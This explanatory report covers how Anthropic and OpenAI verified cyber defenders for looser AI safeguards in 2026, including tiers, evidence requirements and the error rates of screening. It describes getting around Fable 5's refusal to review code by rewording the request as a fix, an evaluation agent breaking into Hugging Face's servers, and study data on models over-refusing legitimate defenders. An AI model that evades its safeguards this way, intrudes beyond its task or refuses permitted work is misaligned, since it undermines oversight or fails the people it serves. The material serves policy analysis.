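# Verifying trusted cyber defenders: who gets access to AI models for security work

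## Why do AI companies check who is asking for help with security work?

AI models that can write and repair software can also find flaws in it and work out how to use them to break in. In response, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, set up trusted access programmes during 2026. These programmes loosen security-related blocks for users the company has vetted. Everyone else gets the full set of safeguards, the trained refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with risky requests. The companies vet users because protecting a computer system and attacking it involve much the same work, and requests for help with either are often worded the same way.

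### The basic terms

OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, has a reputation as one of the most secure in the world. For 27 years it contained a flaw that let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. A new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the flaw in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

A mistake like this is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, in this case the particular way of connecting that crashes the machine. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers and described it publicly after they had fixed it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later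 what it knew without revealing the details now.

People who test security legitimately do, up to a point, what a criminal would do. A bank that relies on OpenBSD firewalls might hire outsiders to attack its network and see whether the crash works there. Testing a system for weaknesses this way, with its owner's agreement, is called a penetration test, and the team that does it is a red team. A software company might also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities under published rules. The finder may be credited in a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

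### The same words from a tester and a criminal

Security work such as writing an exploit or probing a network is dual-use because it can serve defence or attack, depending on who does it and with whose permission. A bank's tester has target authorisation, which is the owner's permission to test a system, and gives the results to the bank. A criminal could send the same request without permission and keep the results, and the request alone wouldn't show which of them sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or a break-in, since the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code.

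Users can say that they have permission, but one study found that models refused more often when they did. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models studied refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of those without one. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When a request included both a sensitive word and a claim of permission, they refused half the time.

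The researchers also removed the claims of permission from refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, since retrying only refused requests can only lower the count. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Campbell and colleagues regard the effect as a failure of alignment, but it makes some sense because, as they point out, attackers often pose as security researchers, and anyone can type a claim of permission. Such a claim becomes useful when somebody checks it, and a model with access only to the conversation cannot check it.

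In June 2026 this ambiguity set off a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model whose safeguards block dual-use security work, and outside researchers had written a paper on ways to get around them. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. According to her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the patches.

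A security patch shows where a flaw was, and a good test of the patch has to trigger that flaw to tell the repaired program from the broken one. A script written to test a patch can therefore also help an attacker exploit machines whose owners have not yet updated.

Moussouris argues that the researchers had not bypassed anything. Defenders find and fix flaws and run tests every day, and she thinks removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at repairing software. The US government responded with an export-control directive, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to comply.

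Her account calls for some caution. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest, chose her, and she believes she is the only outside expert to have read the paper. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Forty-two security executives and researchers signed an open letter against the directive, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, but her fellow signatories had not seen the paper. And because the flaws were already public or planted, the experiment cannot show how well the repair request would find unknown ones in real software. Her main technical point still holds. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so a filter that blocks "review" and allows "fix" sorts requests by their wording and gives no information about who sent them.

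### How capable the models are

This matters because AI models, which were mediocre hackers until recently, have become more capable. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

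That network was small and weakly defended. Its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, on a network the institute had spent five months building.

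The test was in some ways easier than a real break-in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result gives an idea of what those safeguards prevent but does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

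Tests on real software and hardware give similar results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking skills, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". OpenAI nonetheless puts GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for security risk, and the AI Security Institute considers its own results consistent with that. One way for a model to reach this level, as OpenAI defines it, is to find and write working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. If a run costs $168, the price will not deter many attackers, so preventing misuse depends a good deal on whom the company allows to use the model to write exploits.

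### Refuse everyone, allow everyone, or sort

If an AI company refused dual-use security work to everybody, it would block defenders too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had this problem in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent system broke into its servers. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, but the work meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it without the maker's checks. With it they did in hours what would usually take days. The intruding agents came from one of OpenAI's own security evaluations, as the evaluator METR reported in August, but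 the staff did not know that, and the safeguards would also have blocked their work if a criminal had sent the agents.

Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. But stricter safeguards affect much more than exploit code. Anthropic acknowledged that when Fable 5 came back after the June directive, its new safeguards flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests were passed to a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that this routine work is what defenders do every day.

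Letting everyone use AI models for any security work would make things easier for defenders, but it would give attackers the same help. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords. It also describes an attacker who used AI agents in June to test malicious code against different security products and find versions that escaped detection. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to hacking software originally written for red teams, which attackers combine with cheap open models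 or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

That last finding is a problem for every access policy. Attackers refused by Anthropic or OpenAI can still use an open-weight model, and some already get access through other people's accounts, which are resold illegally. The centre also found that none of the weaknesses under attack was new. Its evidence therefore supports the claim that attackers will use whatever AI they can get, but it does not show how much worse things would be if everyone could use the strongest models.

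One option between these two policies is to judge each request by its content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring requests on their technical substance, including how much they would contribute to an attack, how much they would help defence and how often legitimate users would need them. This should give more consistent decisions than a ban on whole topics, and it does not depend on what users say about themselves. But if the tester and the criminal ask for the same exploit, both requests get the same score, so the company must still help both or neither.

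Companies can avoid that problem by checking who their users are, but checking has its own drawbacks. It takes time, requires people to hand over documents, and fails whenever an impostor gets through or an honest researcher cannot produce the right evidence. It also reaches few people at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security capabilities. Anthropic's own programme had about 200 members at the time.

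In practice, the companies mix all three policies. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline) even for vetted users. It leaves everyday secure programming open to anyone and requires vetting for work that falls between these two categories.

### From February to October 2026

OpenAI moved first, starting a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had historically got in the way of good-faith work.

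Anthropic followed on 7 April with Project Glasswing, a plan to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders and withhold it from the public. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could examine their own systems. Anthropic wanted the most important software repaired before rival companies released comparable models. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected those releases within 6 to 18 months, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported.

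On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries. It also said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June according to Contrast Security's *Claude Fable 5*. It did so by accepting less precise safeguards. Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work as a class, and some queries went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 (Alger, 2026, *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch*). A companion model, Mythos 5, went only to defenders and infrastructure providers. The US directive interrupted access to both models later that month.

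The programmes then grew and split into levels. OpenAI launched a security programme named Daybreak in May and added two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more specialised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI now describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so the February pilot continues under both names. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, dated 10 August 2026, OpenAI opened both tiers to approved security firms, which can use the models for clients but cannot pass them on.

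On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a different approach. Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside output-limited tools, products that run a strong model in the background and return only a set result, such as a patch. Customers can then benefit from the model without being able to ask it for an exploit. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three, named Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access. The help page for the new tiers lists code review, at least as part of everyday development, among the tasks that need no vetting. Fable 5 had refused to review code for the researchers in June.

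## What would someone have to prove to count as a trusted defender?

Suppose a woman applies to one of these programmes and says she is a penetration tester whose firm is about to test a bank's network. To treat her as a trusted defender, the AI company has to believe seven things: that she is who she says she is, that she works for the firm, that she knows how to do the job, that the bank has agreed to the test, that she means no harm, that nobody else can use her account, and that her results will reach only the people who should have them. None of these claims guarantees the next. Her name and employer are the easiest to prove, but someone who intends harm could prove both as well.

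### Name, employer, skill and permission

A passport and a live photograph can establish an applicant's legal identity, although forgers sometimes beat such checks. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) puts the cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user and expects it mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The check does not show what the applicant does for a living, so someone with a genuine passport could still claim to work for a firm that dismissed her last year.

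A work email address or a call to the firm can confirm that an applicant works at a security firm. But security firms also employ accountants and sales staff, so working at one doesn't show that the applicant can test a bank's network without crashing its payment system.

To show skill, an applicant could point to professional certificates, CVEs that credit them, or a record of accepted bug-bounty reports. These make the applicant's story more plausible and suggest they are less likely to cause accidents, but they aren't evidence of good character. Much of the risk comes from a small number of highly capable attackers, as Linder and colleagues point out, so a skilled applicant with bad intentions is more dangerous than an unskilled one. Even a skilled, honest tester may lack permission to test a particular system.

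The usual evidence of target authorisation is a signed contract that lists the systems, dates and methods the owner has agreed to. People can still disagree about whether a genuine document was enough. In 2019, authorities in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, two penetration testers from Coalfire Labs, over a security test of the county courthouse. The men had written authorisation from the state's judicial branch (Slashdot, *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*). *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) reports that six law enforcement officials had told them they were free to go before the arrest.

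The defendants agreed in January 2026 to pay De Mercurio and Wynn $600,000. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) presents the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised, although a settlement ends a lawsuit without a court deciding that question. If officials at the scene could disagree about a test that a state body had ordered, an AI company reviewing an uploaded letter will sometimes misjudge whether work is authorised too.

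Permission is also specific to each job. A tester may have a new client every few weeks, so approving her account in March doesn't show that the owner of the system she tests in April has agreed to the test.

### Why intent can only be inferred

A valid contract shows that the bank agreed to a test, but not whether the tester will report a serious flaw or hide it from the bank and sell it. Some security professionals with genuine credentials have turned to crime.

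No document can prove intent, because intent is about what someone will do later. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the US government, describes the same difficulty in screening job applicants, where the examiner has to predict future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different. An AI company can look at an applicant's record and stated plans, but a patient criminal can build the same record as an honest researcher and describe the same plans.

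The wording of a request is also a poor guide. Linder and colleagues compared two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the logs. The requests differed only in a preamble that changed the stated purpose, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating a role makes a difference. They gave models software with known vulnerabilities and asked them to explain a flaw, trigger it, or write a full exploit for it. In one part of the study, covering 50 vulnerabilities, they added a line of context to the requests, for example that the user worked on a security engineering team or was running a penetration test for a client.

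Three of the five models they tested this way behaved much as before. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without the added line, but its compliance with safe ones fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the context. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. With so few tasks, the smaller shifts may be noise. The larger ones suggest that an unverified claim can make one model less useful to honest users and another more useful to criminals.

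Wybitul proposes ignoring what users type about themselves and relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity documents, institutional affiliations and government certificates. This is much better evidence of who is asking, but it only makes a legitimate purpose more likely, since people with a reputation and a career to lose are probably less likely to misuse their access.

The company can also watch what users do once they have access. But attackers can split an attack into small requests that each look ordinary, and honest penetration testers routinely make requests that look like attacks.

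### The account and the results

An honest tester can still lose control of her account. CyberScoop reports that even before large language models, criminals and foreign adversaries were increasingly getting into organisations through stolen accounts and credentials instead of malware or sophisticated exploits. An account that gives access to AI with fewer safeguards would be an attractive target. Requiring a physical security key at login makes theft harder, and unusual activity can reveal that someone else has taken over the account.

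Even if the tester's account is secure, her results could reach criminals. She might write a working exploit, send it to her client in good faith, and learn later that the client was a front for a criminal group. She could show the AI company a contract that names the client, but the company would then have to find out who is behind the client.

Governments face a similar problem with exports of AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that customers declare their line of business and how they will use the computing power, and that the provider check this against official records. The check would be one layer of enforcement and would not be relied on to stop the most determined adversaries. Exploits are harder to track than chips because anyone who receives an exploit can copy it.

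A company could check a tester's name once but would have to check permission and recipients again for every job. Doing this for thousands of users would be a lot of work, so companies have to decide which defenders to admit first and how much proof to demand from each.

### A plan for choosing defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, published *Asymmetry by Design* in 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic had started their programmes. The paper proposes differential access, which means shaping access to AI models so that defenders gain more than attackers do.

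The plan starts with the model. Its developer rates the model's hacking skills from 0, for none, to 6, for those of a well-resourced state, and goes by the highest score in any area. There are three broad approaches, which become stricter as the risk rises:

- **Promote access:** the developer makes a lower-risk model widely available and encourages defenders to use it.
- **Manage access:** the developer sorts users into tiers, with identity checks and monitoring for those who get more.
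- **Deny by default:** the developer gives a very dangerous model, such as one that would let poorly resourced hackers operate like a state, to a few selected defenders. It might also keep the model to itself and run penetration tests for them.

IAPS then sorts defenders by maturity, meaning how well they protect themselves and how easily they can adopt new tools, and by criticality, meaning how much everyone else depends on them. Companies like Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike score high on both, and IAPS calls them keystone defenders. Many power and water utilities are "low-maturity critical actors". They often have old systems and few specialists, so IAPS suggests helping them through the firms that supply and protect them. Independent researchers, bug-bounty hunters and universities are "force multipliers", who are less critical themselves but can quickly use new tools to find flaws in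 software that others rely on.

For independent and academic researchers, IAPS proposed a scheme called dual-use authorisation. Filters would stop most users from getting help with work such as writing exploits. Researchers who had passed an identity check could get that help, but they would have to authenticate whenever they used the advanced features, and the developer might log their activity more closely. IAPS thought this community might include tens of thousands of skilled people. It also suggested that governments could shield from liability any developer that ran such a scheme with suitable safeguards. The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic later set up for vetted users work on much the same principle.

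IAPS's general criteria for choosing defenders suit organisations better than individuals. IAPS suggests that defenders should at least have a moderately mature security set-up, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way to monitor AI use and a record of resolving security incidents. Developers can then consider factors such as market share, number of users and security certifications. A freelance researcher would struggle to show a market share or a record of handling incidents. None of the minimum criteria concerns permission to test a particular target.

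Outsiders have the best chance of qualifying if an institution backs them, such as a university or an established bug-bounty platform. Newcomers have little evidence to offer. Small businesses rank low on maturity and criticality, and IAPS's examples of defenders omit journalists who investigate spyware. Wybitul writes that relying on certificates that are not available everywhere could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests approving those researchers manually in the meantime.

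Independent researchers would also be the most likely to lose access. IAPS expected force multipliers, the group that includes them, to be among the first cut off if a model's abilities or the risk of misuse rose sharply, because the group is large and hard to oversee. Models' hacking abilities have risen sharply since IAPS wrote this.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who helped write the plan, compare it with events a year later in *Beyond Glasswing*. They note that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which the plan had used as examples, had become partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which need staff, money and finished tools as well as a model. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* similarly finds that US federal agencies and operators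 of critical infrastructure seem less involved in the companies' programmes. A water utility without the staff, money or tools to use a model could prove all seven claims and still get little from its access.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any check will let in some hostile applicants and turn away some honest ones. Saebo and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in how AI models handled individual requests. They counted a request as safe if it asked for an explanation of a flaw, or for a way to trigger it that security experts thought would give an attacker little control. Of the seven closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, five refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

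Checking people, like checking requests, can turn away honest users and let in hostile ones, and reducing one mistake can increase the other. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them are hostile. One check passes 95% of honest applicants and 10% of hostile ones. A stricter check passes 80% of honest applicants and 2% of hostile ones.

| | First check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
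| Hostile applicants admitted | 10 | 2 |
| Hostile applicants refused | 90 | 98 |
| Honest applicants admitted | 9,405 | 7,920 |
| Honest applicants refused | 495 | 1,980 |
| Honest share of all refusals | 85% | 95% |

The first check accepts 95% of honest applicants, yet 85% of the people it turns away are honest. Honest applicants outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. The stricter check keeps out eight more hostile applicants but turns away 1,485 more honest ones, or about 186 for each extra hostile applicant.

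The National Research Council found the same pattern when it imagined giving lie-detector tests to 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If the test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. With a more lenient test, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight spies would pass. Based on the research, the council expected tests to be less accurate in practice than both results assume.

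The council also found that the number of false alarms per guilty person caught depends more on the share of guilty people in the group than on the accuracy of the test. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants to the AI programme were hostile, the stricter check would refuse about 1,870 more honest applicants for each extra hostile one it kept out. Companies can only guess how many applicants are actually hostile.

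Which check is better depends on how much harm a hostile user can do. With 100 hostile applicants, the stricter check is worth it only if admitting one of them does more harm than refusing 186 honest ones. If refusing an honest applicant costs $1,000 in lost work and unrepaired flaws, the break-even point is about $186,000 of damage per hostile user. If each hostile user would do $10,000 of damage, the less strict check is better. If one of the 100 would instead do $50 million, the average rises to about $510,000 and the stricter check is better.

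That calculation assumes that the stricter check stops all hostile applicants equally well. Someone able to do $50 million of damage is probably better than most at obtaining false papers or a respectable job. If that person would pass either check, the stricter one would keep out only attackers who could do $10,000 of damage, and would not be worth using. The National Research Council had a similar worry about lie detectors, since serious spies have the most reason and resources to learn to beat them.

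The harm should also include only what attackers could not have done without the programme. Saebo and colleagues found that three open-weight models rarely refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Access to a model no better than these adds little to what an attacker can already do. A much stronger model adds more, so it makes sense to use a lenient check for routine defensive work and a stricter one for writing exploits with the best models.

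A second review of refused applicants can reduce the number of honest people wrongly turned away. The council advised that, if agencies used lie detectors for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Suppose a reviewer re-examined all 585 people the first check refused, and passed 95% of the honest ones and 2% of the hostile ones. About 470 honest applicants would then get in, along with about two hostile ones.

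Attackers can also apply again under other names. Someone with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. Identity checks cannot establish intent, but they make it harder for one person to pose as ten applicants.

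## How do Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both first check who an applicant is, and ask for more as the work gets closer to a real attack. Anthropic publishes a list of documents that can qualify a team. OpenAI publishes the stages of its review and the factors it considers, but not how much evidence is enough.

Both companies change their rules often. Anthropic dates its current rules 6 October 2026, and the table shows them as they stood on 2 December. OpenAI shows only how long ago it last edited a page, so the table shows its tiers as they stood on 30 November.

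| | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | Anthropic: Specialized Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | OpenAI: Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Penetration tests, attack tools, exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure, highest-severity techniques | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Penetration tests, exploits, vulnerability research |
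| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Organisations (some individuals have access as an exception) |
| Newest models with looser safeguards | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The same | The same | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 | No limit stated | No limit stated |
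| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set | None stated | None stated |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's three tiers offer the same models but differ in which requests the models will help with. Someone with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 to reverse-engineer malware or confirm that a reported vulnerability is real. Only members of an organisation with Red Team Access can have it write attack tools or run a penetration test.

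Anthropic has widened access to its strongest models. In August, it wrote that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model. Its verification programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models at that time. Less than seven weeks later, it opened Mythos to individual researchers, with the safeguards set for defensive work. The safeguards on its general-use models still "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

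Specialized Access is for testing systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks banks use to send each other money. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for it, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

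The limits of 75 and 25 users apply to the team named in the application, and an organisation cannot give spare places to other staff. In Claude Console, where customers manage their use of the models through an API (a connection for software), every administrator also counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

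No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage to the physical world, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious intent. In an approval email of 2 September, when the programme had only one level, Anthropic (2026) also ruled out ransomware development. Attackers can avoid the ban on stated malicious intent by not stating theirs. The ban on denial-of-service attacks also restricts defenders, since companies sometimes hire testers to find out whether their systems would survive one.

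Anthropic warns approved members that the safeguards may still block work their tier permits. The September email directed them to a form for reporting such mistakes.

### What Anthropic asks applicants to show

Everyone starts with an identity check. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access then describe the security work, accept the terms and confirm some basic account security. They don't have to prove their skill.

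Red Team Access requires evidence about the team, and the requirements depend on what kind of team it is.

| Applicant | Everything in this column | And one item from this column |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance | Staff with certificates in offensive security; public research or talks; a redacted internal test report |
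| Government red team | The team's name, lead and rough size; the same confirmation about each test | The same three choices |
| Security or penetration testing firm | Nothing further | In the firm's own name: authority to issue CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams; a recent CVE credit; a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive certificates; a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | Nothing further |

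An in-house team can prove that its organisation has a security programme by citing the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate or auditor's report under a recognised security standard, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. An operator of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in its sector, and must also supply its listing in the sector's registry.

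Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a listing on the certificate issuer's page. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

These lists are good at showing that a team exists and has done security work before, but much weaker at showing that it has permission to test a particular system. In-house and government teams have to confirm that someone approves each test, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approvals. The lists for testing firms don't include approval, even though those firms attack other people's systems. Anthropic handles client work through a separate application about how the firm's service runs.

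Anthropic may still refuse an organisation that has good documents. In an October version of the help page, it listed reasons for refusal that applied whatever certificates an organisation held. It considered whether the organisation's main business was defence, whether local law could compel it to hand over access, and how likely the capabilities were to end up elsewhere. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By 2 December the page no longer included this list. Anthropic may still apply the same criteria, but an applicant who reads only the current page would not know about them.

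### Security controls

The vetting covers the applicant's computers as well as its staff, because a stolen account would give a criminal a member's access. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It must also replace its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must resist phishing, meaning that a fake login page cannot capture and reuse it, and long-lived API keys will no longer work.

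Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant logins, accounts on the organisation's own domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one central login for everything) and managed devices with malware protection.

Organisations attest that these controls are in place, and Claude Console enforces a few of them directly. For example, a Defense Access workspace stays inactive while it allows API keys that last longer than seven days, and organisations in the two higher tiers must switch off API keys there altogether. Anthropic describes no similar enforcement of background checks or network limits, so those depend more on the organisation's attestation.

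### What OpenAI's two tiers unlock

OpenAI's tiers differ in the models they cover as well as in the work they permit. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Daybreak Red loosens them on those models and the newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work.

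When OpenAI introduced the tiers on 10 August, the Blue tier made almost no difference to how often models would respond to advanced offensive requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the internal test that measured this.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
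| GPT-5.6 Sol, full safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI's safeguards have two layers. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removed the filters but left the trained refusals in place. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer requests. In one example, someone asked for a tool that gets past the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester might want that tool to show a client what an intruder could steal.

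OpenAI chose advanced requests for this test, so the results don't show how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response. They also measure whether a model answers, not how good its answers are. The two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best in a harder one, building a full exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, under the standard step limit. So Blue did not block all exploit work, and how the task reached the model seems to have mattered a good deal.

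In August, Red approval therefore mainly meant that the model refused fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

Since then the gap between the tiers has widened. In August, Blue members got looser safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as state of the art for security tasks. By the end of November, they had the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, they got looser safeguards only if they belonged to an organisation that also had Red approval. An individual in OpenAI's lowest tier therefore has to use an older model to get looser safeguards, while an individual in Anthropic's lowest tier can use its newest Mythos model for defensive work.

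Red members need a separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which appeared on 5 November. By default, those who connect through the API must also register their network addresses in advance, so that a stolen key would not work from anywhere else. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which is an attempt to make the model itself take some account of which targets are authorised.

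### How OpenAI reviews applications

An organisation starts by filling in a form. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks, among other things, whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether the organisation may have Blue, Red or both. An organisation with Red must make its staff use single sign-on.

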